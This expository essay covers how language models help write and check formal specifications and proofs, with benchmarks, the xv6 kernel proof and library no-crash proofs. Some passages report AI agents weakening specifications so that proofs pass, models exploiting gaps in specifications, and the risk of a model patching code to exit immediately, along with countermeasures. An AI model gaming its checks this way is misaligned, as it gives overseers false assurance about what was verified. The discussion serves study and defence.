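Wang and colleagues prepared about 15 cases per function, made up of right outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. At least one case exposed a problem in 1,672 of the 7,081 accepted attempts (24%). To find out what such cases miss, they also changed specifications that matched the reference, each in a known direction.

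| Change to the specification | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Looser precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 |
| Looser postcondition | 415 | 334 |

The zero is expected, because the researchers kept a stricter postcondition only if the existing code still met it, and the right outputs came from code that presumably behaves the same way. A postcondition made stricter in this way may still rule out a different correct program later.

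Some of the other misses came from badly chosen cases. In one task, the researchers deleted the condition N > 0, and no case caught the deletion because every invalid input also had an array of the wrong length. An input that violated only N > 0 would have caught it.

### Plant faults in the code

The third procedure is mutation testing. It needs a program that verifies against the specification, such as this one (with its invariants left out):

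```
{
  ys := [];
  for i := 0 to |xs|
  {
    if xs[i] !in ys { ys := ys + [xs[i]]; }
  }
}
```

Make one small change at a time and run the verifier on each altered program, or mutant.

| Change | Output for [3, 1, 3, 2] | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Append every value without the test | [3, 1, 3, 2] | Rejects |
| Reverse the test | [ ] | Rejects |
| Stop one value early | [3, 1] | Rejects |
| Append 0 instead of the value | [0, 0, 0, 0] | Rejects |
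| Put each new value at the front | [2, 1, 3] | Accepts |
| Look for the value in `xs[..i]` instead of `ys` | [3, 1, 2] | Accepts |

The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the verifier rejects, here 4/6 or 67%. The fifth mutant shows that the specification doesn't constrain order. The author could add a requirement that the output be what remains after deleting some elements of the input, which rules out [2, 1, 3] and raises the score to 5/6.

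The score can't go higher, because the sixth mutant is not faulty. It looks for the value among the earlier inputs instead of in the output, and both searches always give the same answer. A low score may therefore just mean that many of the changes were harmless. A high score can also mislead, since a mutant may fail only because the old invariants no longer fit it, and the changes may all miss the gap in the specification.

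Silva and colleagues' tool found no better evidence than the mutation score for 324 methods. Of the 72 whose specifications allowed only one output, 61 scored below 100%, while 21 of the 252 whose specifications allowed several outputs scored 100%. Reading the surviving mutants is therefore more useful than relying on the score, but it takes a person's time. Every mutant also needs a run of the verifier, and the tool produced about 230 mutants per method with every kind of mutation enabled.

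### Try to prove that only one output is possible

Dafny can also test whether a specification fixes the output uniquely. Call the method twice on the same input and assert that the results are equal:

```
method Check(xs: seq<int>)
  requires forall x :: x in xs ==> x > 0
{
  var ys := Dedup(xs);
  var zs := Dedup(xs);
  assert ys == zs;
}
```

Dafny uses only the postconditions of `Dedup`, not its body, so the proof succeeds only if any two outputs that meet them are equal.

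Here it fails, and the specification is at fault. Deleting the second 3 from [3, 1, 3, 2] leaves [3, 1, 2], and deleting the first leaves [1, 3, 2]. Both meet every postcondition. "Keeping the order" doesn't settle which copy to keep, so somebody has to ask. If the answer is the first copy, the author can require the output's values to be in order of their first appearance in the input. The output is then unique. It contains each value once, and two different values can't first appear at the same position, so there is only one way to order them. (Dafny may need a few hints to find this proof.)

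*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test to grade specifications without a reference specification. Dafny must prove that any output meeting the postconditions equals what the code returns. A specification for the larger of two integers `a` and `b` fails this test if it requires only that the result be at least `a`. In three older Dafny benchmarks, only 76%, 61% and 43% of the entries passed.

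Some of those proofs may have failed because of the prover's limits rather than a gap in the specification. To tell the two cases apart, Silva and colleagues' tool first tries the two-call proof. If that fails, it generates mutants of the program, keeps those that verify, and runs them on random inputs that meet the precondition. If a mutant's output differs from the original program's, the specification allows more than one output for that input. Anyone can recheck either result with Dafny.

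They applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, one of them *VeriEquivBench*. The tool settled 91.3% of them in 58 hours of processor time. The researchers settled four of the others by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 settled the remaining 336 for about $90. In total, 587 specifications allowed only one output and 3,323 allowed several.

That 85% doesn't represent specifications in general, because *VeriEquivBench* includes many that its makers knew to be incomplete. The results for single-method files are more informative. Of the 359 specifications in those files that the benchmark labelled strong, 252 (70%) allowed several outputs. Human labels in the other benchmark were more accurate but not perfect, as 19 of 218 specifications were labelled strong and still allowed several outputs.

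The proof of uniqueness took a median of 2.6 seconds when it worked without hints. It needed hints for 72 of the 587 specifications that allow only one answer, and those hints had a median length of 32 lines, so a failed proof alone is weak evidence of a gap in the specification. Uniqueness is also the wrong goal when several answers are acceptable, as with two equally short routes.

A specification can allow only one output, and that output can still be wrong. If the postcondition is `ys == []` and the program returns the empty list, the two match. The table of right and wrong answers would catch this, because the specification rejects the right answer [3, 1, 2]. Zeng and colleagues found similar mistakes when they had models from 2025 write both code and specification for new problems. GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs, 2.65% with four tries per problem, but many of those pairs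 solved only a simplified version of the problem.

### Ask for the worst program that passes

Another way to find gaps is to ask a model, preferably one that didn't write the specification, for the most useless program that still verifies. For the first draft of `Dedup`, a good answer is a program that always returns the empty list. The repaired specification allows only one output for each input, but a program that meets it can still be uselessly slow. It could try every arrangement of the distinct values until it finds the right one, which could take 77 years for 20 values, as with sorting.

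Simple attempts often succeed. One mutation in *DafnyCert* replaces the whole body with default values such as 0 or an empty list. It exposed 69% of a sample of 431 specifications that allowed several outputs. One of these, which the benchmark had labelled strong, was for a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition required only that the number not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore verifies, even though the original program returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

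Silva and colleagues describe a gap in the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Other researchers wrote a small patch that turned off the removal of duplicate requests, and the patched system still verified.

The procedure takes a few prompts and some runs of the verifier. If the model finds no bad program, the specification may still allow one that a more inventive model might find. The procedure is most useful for specifications that deliberately allow several outputs, because the uniqueness proof can't help there.

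### Compare with a second specification

The last procedure is the most expensive. Give the original request to a second person or model who has not seen the first specification, and try to prove the two specifications equivalent. It helps if the second has a different form. For `Dedup` it could be a recursive definition:

dedup([ ]) = [ ]

dedup(xs + [x]) = dedup(xs) if x is in xs, and dedup(xs) + [x] otherwise

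This keeps the first copy of each value. If the second author had kept the last copy instead, the proof would fail, because the two specifications would give different results for [3, 1, 3, 2]: [3, 1, 2] and [1, 3, 2]. The comparison catches misreadings that only one author made, as well as forgotten clauses, but it needs a second full specification and a proof that may be hard to find.

*VerusEval* compares each specification with a reference by trying to prove that their preconditions are equivalent and that their postconditions are too. The comparison flagged all but six of the 1,672 attempts that the example cases had flagged, and many more. Of the attempts that passed every available example case, Verus could prove only 63% equivalent to the reference. Overall, 42.3% of the accepted attempts passed the study's three checks: triviality, example cases and comparison with the reference.

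The other 57.7% were not all wrong. Over half of the flagged attempts were flagged only because a proof of equivalence failed. About 24% of all accepted attempts either failed a case or had a condition that was proved trivial. The models, which included GPT-4o, were fairly old, so newer ones may well do better.

When two specifications differ, the reference may be the one at fault. For example, the reference for a function that returns the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to be in the array. This is the same gap as in `Largest` without `m in xs`. All 11 accepted attempts from five models included the missing requirement, and all failed the comparison. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 passed. They reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious, and 36 appeared to have defects.

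*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* examines CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems with reference specifications written by people. Language models found errors in 80 of the references. The researchers checked these findings, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of them. For another 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, so a good specification could fail the comparison with the reference. The comparison can also pass when it shouldn't, because any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent.

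### Grading specification and code together

A model that writes both specification and code can fail at either, so some benchmarks count a success only when both are good. *VeriCodeBench*, which *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* introduces, has 100 problems each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model writes a specification, which is then frozen, and writes code to meet it. A verifier for the language checks the code. Separately, a solver checks whether the specification implies each item on a hidden list of requirements that people wrote. (For preconditions the implication runs the other way, so that a model gains nothing by excluding valid inputs.)

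Across four models, 71.0% of the programs verified, but only 44.1% both verified and had a specification that covered every requirement. So about 38% of the verified programs had a specification that the solver found incomplete.

The paper's own method, *CodeNova*, combines the step-by-step specification writing described earlier with code repairs based on the verifier's error messages. It raised joint success to 49.1%, and to 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the four models.

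With DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, repairing only the code raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number of joint successes only from 8 to 11. A better specification can also make the code harder to verify. When Kimi K2.7 Code wrote its Rust specifications step by step, they covered more of the requirements, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60, so someone comparing only the verifier's results would have chosen the worse specifications.

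Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, start from existing code. Their benchmark has 884 tasks, and the main results come from a core of 602. An agent receives a Python program and must produce a Lean version with theorems about it and proofs. The score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1 and takes the cube root. The numbers are the share of files that compile, the rate of theorems with finished proofs, and how well the theorems match those in a reference file. For Codex with GPT-5.4 this gives

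(1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

An ordinary average would be 0.45, because the perfect compile rate would make up for the other two. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and no system scored above 0.156 on how well its theorems matched the reference.

One task in Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* launch post shows why matching matters. The function copies one block of bytes into another and refuses if the source is too long. A theorem about what the function returns after a successful copy does not rule out overflow. The theorem that distinguishes the safe function from the unsafe one is that a copy succeeds only if the source fits.

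The low match scores are weaker evidence than they look because a language model estimated them, which is unreliable, and because an agent may state useful theorems that the reference file doesn't contain. The rate of finished proofs, which doesn't depend on the model's judgment, was also low.

### When one model writes everything

Suppose a model writes the specification, the code and the proof, and the only test is whether the verifier accepts them. If a proof fails, the model can fix the code, find a better proof or weaken the specification, and weakening the specification is often the easiest.

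This can happen without any intent to cheat. Say that half of a model's specifications are weak, and that it gets a program past the verifier 90% of the time with a weak specification but only 30% of the time with a good one. The share of accepted results that have a weak specification is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If developers then train the model on its accepted results, three quarters of the training examples will have weak specifications. Tan's models learned to exploit gaps in specifications they couldn't change, and doing so would have been even easier if they had also written the specifications.

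In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a verifier can accept a program while proving little about what it does. They rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The files did contain test cases, but in a form that Dafny assumes to be true during the proof and checks only when the program runs.

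Even so, 92.6% of the programs passed the benchmark's basic tests, though Dafny had proved little about them beyond that they terminate and don't crash. The researchers acknowledge that the 1.9% figure is a harsh measure, because a postcondition can be good without referring to a separate definition.

The same team's own system requires that reference for every component. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, though errors in translation or in the tests could produce the same failures.

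The main remedy, as in the vericoding loop, is to prevent whoever writes the code from changing the specification. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of larger Lean projects, a curator fixes the definitions, function signatures and specifications, and the agent supplies only code and proofs. A separate program grades them. But if the fixed specification is wrong, an honest agent can't succeed. Curators can therefore receive machine-checked evidence of a defect. For the first draft of `Dedup`, such evidence could be a proof that no list meets the precondition.

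The other remedy from that loop is to check for unproved assumptions such as `assume false`. The checker in *DafnyCert* rebuilds each file from the original and requires everything outside the marked gaps to be byte-for-byte identical. It then rejects any `assume` statement in the gaps and any lemma that Dafny would accept without proof. The researchers could therefore use the 336 certificates from Claude without trusting Claude. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` adds.

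These remedies protect a specification from later changes but don't improve it. If the same model wrote it, someone else should run the six procedures before freezing it.

### Mistakes that all the procedures share

All six procedures compare the specification with examples, code or another specification. If both reflect the same misunderstanding, they will agree. Silva and colleagues found one specification that allowed exactly one output for every input, but that output did not match the English description.

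The same could be true of `Dedup`. A shop that asks to "remove the duplicates" from its list of orders may want the customers who ordered exactly once, in which case the right answer for [3, 1, 3, 2] would be [1, 2]. But most programmers and most models would read the request as we did. They would choose [3, 1, 2] as the right example, write code that returns it, and write a second specification that requires it. The final specification would pass every test in this section. The shop could quickly correct the mistake, but only if somebody showed it the input and the output.

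## Why small programs verify and large systems resist

`Dedup` is only a few lines long, yet the first draft of its specification had several faults. A file system or a messaging app has hundreds of functions that share data, so there is much more to get wrong. Verifying software takes two kinds of work: specifying what the code must do and what it may assume, and proving that the code meets that specification. Both take more effort as the software grows, but language models have greatly reduced the effort of proving and only somewhat reduced the effort of specifying.

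Before language models, the usual benchmark was the operating-system kernel seL4. Verifying it took 20 person-years, or about two lines of C per working day. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate that building it took only about two person-years. Tolmach and Klaus add that experts worked on the specification for years before any of the proofs mattered.

If stating what makes a program correct takes a fifth of a project's effort and proving it correct takes the rest, then eliminating the effort of proving would still leave that fifth. Only making correctness easier to state could reduce the effort further.

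### How errors add up

Suppose a system has 50 parts, and each is right with an independent chance of 98%. The chance that all 50 are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

For the whole system to have a 95% chance of being correct, each part would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands a file format will probably get it wrong everywhere. An entirely correct system is therefore more likely than the formula suggests, but the chance still falls as the system grows.

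A verifier largely solves this problem for the code, since it rejects any part that doesn't meet its specification. The specifications of the parts can be wrong too, but using the parts to prove a theorem about the whole system exposes many of these errors. A specification that is too weak won't support the larger proof, as with the absolute-value method. With such a theorem, people need to check only the theorem itself and the assumptions about the system's surroundings. Without one, they would need to check the specification of every part, which means 50 specifications for a system of 50 verified parts.

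Parts that work alone may also fail when combined. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that may interact, or 45 pairs for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100. Good design keeps the parts in most pairs from affecting each other, but somebody has to know which pairs can still interact.

### What a system adds

`Largest` is easy partly because it has a small interface, with one list as input and one number as output. Nothing else changes the list while it runs, and it doesn't use a disk or a network. Its two postconditions are also shorter than its code, so a person can check them by reading them.

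An operating-system kernel has none of these advantages. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel that students use for lab exercises. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its developers didn't design it for verification. The proofs exposed ten bugs, several of which would be impossible in a function like `Largest`.

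One bug came from two processes using the file system at once:

1. Process A deletes a file. The kernel marks the file's record on disk as free and releases the lock that protected it.
2. Before the kernel notes in memory that A has finished with the record, process B creates a new file and gets the same record.
3. B deletes its file. The kernel's count shows that someone else is still using the record, so the kernel doesn't free it.
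4. A finishes. The record is now marked as in use, but no file refers to it, and it stays lost until the next reboot.

Testing could easily miss this bug, because it appears only if B acts during a short gap in A's work. Two processes that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such processes in about 5.6 trillion.

Another bug appeared only when part of an operation failed. When a program writes to a file, xv6 copies the data from the program's memory, where it may span two pages. If the second page was invalid, xv6 returned an error, but it had already copied the data from the first page without logging the change. Anyone who read the file got the new data for a while and later got the old data again. So a specification for writing to a file has to cover what the file contains when a write fails partway.

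A third bug depended on the hardware. A RISC-V processor can keep copies of instructions in a cache without updating them when memory changes. The kernel didn't clear this cache when it loaded a new program, so the processor could run instructions left over from an earlier one. A proof can expose such a bug only if the formal model of the hardware includes the cache.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an existing formal description of RISC-V, written in a language called Sail, and added shared memory, a disk, serial ports and power failures. Some older software may have no such description to start from. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, a language that may lack a formal definition of what its programs mean.

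Systems also change. The xv6 proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so a small edit to the source can move addresses and break proofs throughout. Few human proof engineers would want to repair them after every edit, but an agent did so within several hours each time. If the requirement changes too, somebody has to restate it.

### Choices before the first proof

A concurrent queue is much smaller than a kernel and already raises most of these problems. Several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, use it to pass items to one another. The code that removes an item might be:

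```
if count > 0 {
  x := items[first];
  first := first + 1;
  count := count - 1;
}
```

This works with one thread. But if two threads run it when one item is left, both can read `count` as 1 before either changes it, and both can take the same item.

Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a concurrent queue to list the decisions people have to make before they prove anything. The first is which property to prove, and a bad queue can satisfy any one of the usual candidates.

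| Property | Requirement | A bad queue that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The code never touches memory it shouldn't | One that throws every item away |
| First in, first out | Items come out in the order they went in | One that gives the same item to two threads |
| Linearizability | Each call appears to take effect at one instant between its start and its end | One that freezes if a thread stops while holding a lock |
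| Lock freedom | Some thread can always finish its call, even if others stop | One that returns the wrong items |

The memory model defines when one processor's writes become visible to another. A thread might store an item and then increase `count`. If the hardware reorders those writes, another thread can read the new count before the item is visible, and then read whatever was in the item's place before. The xv6 proof assumes that each processor's writes become visible in order but that its reads may happen out of order, so the theorem doesn't apply to chips with looser rules.

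If the formal model assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, the proof doesn't cover what the queue does when memory runs out. The xv6 theorem allows for failed requests and lists the error messages that may result.

The queue may also call a user-supplied function, for example to process each item it removes. If that function adds something to the same queue, it re-enters the queue's code before the earlier call has finished. The specification must either forbid this or define what happens. Finally, it must define which operations are atomic, meaning that no other thread can observe them half done.

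A prover can't make these choices, because each produces a different theorem and several may be true. The right theorem depends on who will use the queue and what machine it will run on.

### One property for 123 libraries

The October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, avoided most of this work by proving that a program never crashes, a property that means the same thing for every program. They also reused existing tests, so they didn't have to write a specification for each library.

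The tests come from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries continuously. Each library comes with one or more fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

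1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for a RISC-V processor. It inserts checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. A script combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem. People don't write any part of it by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
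4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The script then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program terminates normally, without endless loops, crashes, memory errors or failed assertions. This must hold for every response the modelled operating system may give and every way it may lay out memory. Some harnesses also contain their own assertions, such as a check that compressed data decompresses to the original, and the theorem covers those too.

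In step 4, the model could easily cheat by patching a program to stop immediately. To discourage this, the developers penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

The pipeline covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof of about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. People don't need to read these lines, because Rocq checks them, but they do need to trust the harness, the theorem's wording, the formal models of the processor and operating system, Rocq itself, and the machine it runs on.

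Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

A program can return wrong answers without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns such bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The no-crash theorem doesn't cover these bugs unless a harness checks the program's answers.

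### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

The proofs cover single-threaded RISC-V programs with every library built in. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different C library, glibc. A mistake in the source code will often affect programs on all these processors, so the proofs are useful evidence for people with ordinary computers. But glibc or a compiler for another processor can introduce other bugs.

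In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a first step towards closing this gap. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September and by the end of October had a Lean proof about complete runs of an x86 program built with glibc.

Much of the difficulty came from code outside the program itself. Before a C program's own code starts, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the C library used in the RISC-V proofs. For example, the start-up code compares two strings, which takes 14 instructions with four branches in musl. The version glibc used on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimized for speed.

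The theorem is that every run reaching the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can print first. The theorem assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a memory request, and no interference from outside the process. Zellic published this as a research preview with proofs about a few programs, so it doesn't yet match the scale of the 123 libraries.

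### What a fuzz harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications at all. Their example is a small library with functions to open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The read function should never go past the end of the data, so it must compare the requested length with the number of bytes remaining. Instead, it mistakenly compares the requested length with the total length.

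Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes at a time. The first read works and leaves 24 bytes. On the second, the function compares 40 with the total of 64 instead of the remaining 24, so it reads 16 bytes past the end.

The fuzz harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The total and the remaining length are equal on the first read, so the mistake has no effect, and the theorem that the harness never crashes is true. But any program that reads the stream twice, as programs normally do, can still trigger the bug in the library.

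Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness" instead. It interprets the input bytes as a list of calls, such as open, read, read, close, so that a proof about every input covers every legal sequence of calls. It must skip illegal calls, such as reading a closed stream, because a crash they cause is the caller's fault. So someone has to work out the rules for using the library, which developers often leave scattered through the code and documentation.

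They had agents write such harnesses for 29 of the libraries and checked the harnesses by hand. On average, the new harnesses call 89.3% of a library's public functions, while the fuzz harnesses call 22.1%. The 22.1% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because one call to a decompressor can run a lot of internal code that the measure doesn't include. But even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

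The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 public functions each. A harness for either would be too long for people to review properly, and the researchers didn't want to rely on an unreviewed specification. The difficulty of specifying what the libraries should do was the obstacle, before anyone had attempted a proof.

They also have not proved that the libraries meet the new specifications, which they offer as a challenge to others. These proofs will be harder. A prover can follow one fixed sequence of calls from a fresh start, but to cover arbitrary sequences it needs an invariant that holds after every legal call. For the stream, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the data, and the faulty read function breaks it. A real library may need invariants about many linked structures in memory and about which part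 of the program must free them.

The fuzz-harness proofs are still worth having. For one sequence of calls, a proof covers every input below 64 MB, which no amount of fuzzing can do. But people may see "verified" next to a library's name and assume the proofs cover everything the library does.

### When someone has already written the specification

When software has to follow a published standard, much of its specification is already written. According to OpenNET, Anthropic also used Claude to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib compression format. This is a much stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash. Somebody still has to translate the standard from English into logic and check the translation, but the standard already defines what each byte means.

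Encrypted messaging is similar, because cryptographers had worked out what Signal's protocol should guarantee long before anyone asked a language model to verify the code. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, with a proof of over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million lines, perhaps because the two counts include different files.

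The verified program is again a harness. It covers setting up a two-person conversation and exchanging messages, and leaves out the rest of Signal's library. But the theorem is about secrecy and similar guarantees, which matter more to Signal's users than whether the program crashes.

Proof now scales well where one short property fits every program, or where people have already agreed on what the software must do. In the first case, the property only has to be stated once for all 123 libraries. In the second, somebody did most of the work of specifying the software years ago. Most business software has neither advantage, since its rules are particular to one company and often nobody has written them down.

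### Verifying a whole repository

The xv6 project comes closest to showing how much work it now takes to verify an entire system without a ready-made specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days, starting from only the idea. Their proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 8,725 machine instructions. That is about 183 lines per instruction, over five times the ratio in the no-crash proofs. They have since ported the proof to Lean.

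The main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of the listed error messages. This holds for any timing of the processor cores, and the system still behaves correctly when it restarts after a power failure. The theorem also covers several other commands, and files that must survive a reboot. Proving it requires showing that the kernel manages memory, processes, interrupts and the disk correctly, because a serious mistake in any of these could change the output.

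This is a good way to keep the statement short. A reader can understand the example without knowing how the kernel allocates memory, and the specifications of the kernel's functions have to be strong enough to prove it. When the researchers began this proof, the system call specifications turned out to be too weak. The researchers and the agent revised these specifications many times, and each round took about an hour.

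A system that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers also ran xv6 and checked that it prints. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every process eventually makes progress, or that secret data can't leak from one process to another.

The researchers laid out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the specifications and the layers between them. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper, but they didn't have to inspect the proofs.

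The researchers also had to keep the agents from changing the specifications. At first, each function's specification, definitions and proof were in one file, and agents would weaken the specification to make the proof easier. Moving the specifications into separate files made it clear what the agents were allowed to edit.

Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) divided the work in the same way in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. They verified parts of a library that decompresses files. People controlled the specifications and formal models throughout, while agents wrote proofs and made revisions that people had approved. One function alone took 1,595 agent sessions.

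Stating correctness formally can expose bugs before there is any code to verify. According to category.xyz, engineers working on the Monad blockchain began from a design document and found the first bug within a few weeks, while writing a formal model and trying to prove that the system would always collect its fees. They later proved that the actual C++ function was equivalent to the formal model. This proof matters because a formal model can differ from the code, and the formal models that language models write for large systems often do.

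So size alone no longer explains why systems are hard to verify, at least up to several thousand lines. Two people verified xv6, which is roughly as long as seL4, in months. The theorems differ, so the effort isn't exactly comparable. The result also doesn't show what would happen with a modern browser or the whole Linux kernel, which are thousands of times longer and have no example as simple as `echo hello world` that would exercise most of the code.

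### Where the bugs in verified systems are

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs. These tend to be in parts that the proofs leave out or rely on without proving.

lean-zip, for example, is an implementation of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which Claude attacked the code, with the theorems and documentation removed so that Claude wouldn't know it was verified. Claude's 16 fuzzers made over 105 million runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs elsewhere.

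The first was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and this code used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash.

The second was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime asked for 24 + n bytes of memory, and it kept the total in a 64-bit number, which returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. With the largest possible n,

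24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes but let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A malicious ZIP file could also trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix, which makes such a request fail with an out-of-memory error.

The round-trip theorem was true all along, because it doesn't cover malicious files and takes the runtime for granted.

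Earlier studies found the same pattern. The post about lean-zip cites a 2011 study that tested C compilers and found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or produce wrong results. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about files, networks or libraries.

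This makes the boundary a good place to test. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for proofs about small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers fuzzed it by running it on about 64 million altered inputs, alongside an unverified checker that does the same job. The verified checker never crashed or hung. The same inputs exposed several bugs in the unverified one, two of which no other method had found. Fuzzing tests what the proof assumes, such as how the compiled C code behaves on a real machine, though it can't strengthen the proof itself.

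The formal model of the hardware can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the Sail description of RISC-V when they couldn't prove something that should have been true. The description allowed one processor to accidentally restore a page of memory that another had just removed. They found a second mistake in the tool that translates the description into Lean. For "A and B", Sail evaluates B only if A is true, but the Lean version always evaluated both, so any side effects of B happened even when A was false.

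Other projects depend on the same translation. The Ethereum Foundation lists it among the things one has to trust in the Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a RISC-V program ran correctly. The bug doesn't necessarily affect those proofs, but when someone finds a fault in a shared tool, a list like this lets other people check whether they relied on it.

The theorem may also be flawed. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the documents for finished work, expecting that to be all of them. The agent replied that the theorem about surviving power failures was vacuous. The theorem assumed that after every reboot the disk held a fresh copy of the original files, so nothing that happened before a power failure could do any damage. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it.

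An example would have exposed the mistake. In one session that the final theorem covers, the user writes the word "again" to a file, restarts the machine and reads the word back. Under the faulty assumption, the file would have disappeared during the restart, so no one could have proved that the word comes back.

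## Fluent code and the conventions nobody wrote down

The first version of the xv6 theorem about power failures held even if every restart wiped the user's files. Design documents don't need to say that a saved file should survive a restart, because every computer user knows it. Other expectations are known only within one trade or one company. An unstated convention is a rule that practitioners of a field follow and expect but that the specification doesn't contain. A language model that writes a specification, or code from one, has to get these rules elsewhere.

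### Strong tea

English grammar allows "powerful tea", but English speakers say "strong tea". They also say "a powerful computer", and hardly ever "a strong computer". Speakers learn this by hearing others talk, and most notice it only when a foreigner gets it wrong.

Trades have similar customs. An accountant who finds a wrong entry in the books usually leaves it in place and adds a second entry that cancels it. A programmer expects a function called `isEmpty` not to change the list. Newcomers learn most of these customs by working with people who already follow them.

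The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of a cyclist. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. If the bicycle leans at an angle θ and moves at speed v, the curve that keeps it from falling has a radius r given by

1/r = g tan θ / v²

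where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists obey this formula without knowing it, and someone who has only memorised the formula will still fall off. Polanyi concluded that people pass on such skills by example, because they can't put them fully into instructions.

Language models also learn from examples. Their training text contains "strong tea" many times and "powerful tea" very rarely, so they learn to write "strong tea" without being given a rule. A convention that nobody can state may therefore still be easy for a model to learn, if its training text contains enough examples.

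An idiom consists only of words, so the evidence for it always appears in text. A convention about software often concerns something outside the text, such as what a tax office accepts or what a warehouse does with a cancelled order, and the code may follow the convention without mentioning it. If only one company has the convention, the evidence is in that company's private code and emails, and in what its staff know.

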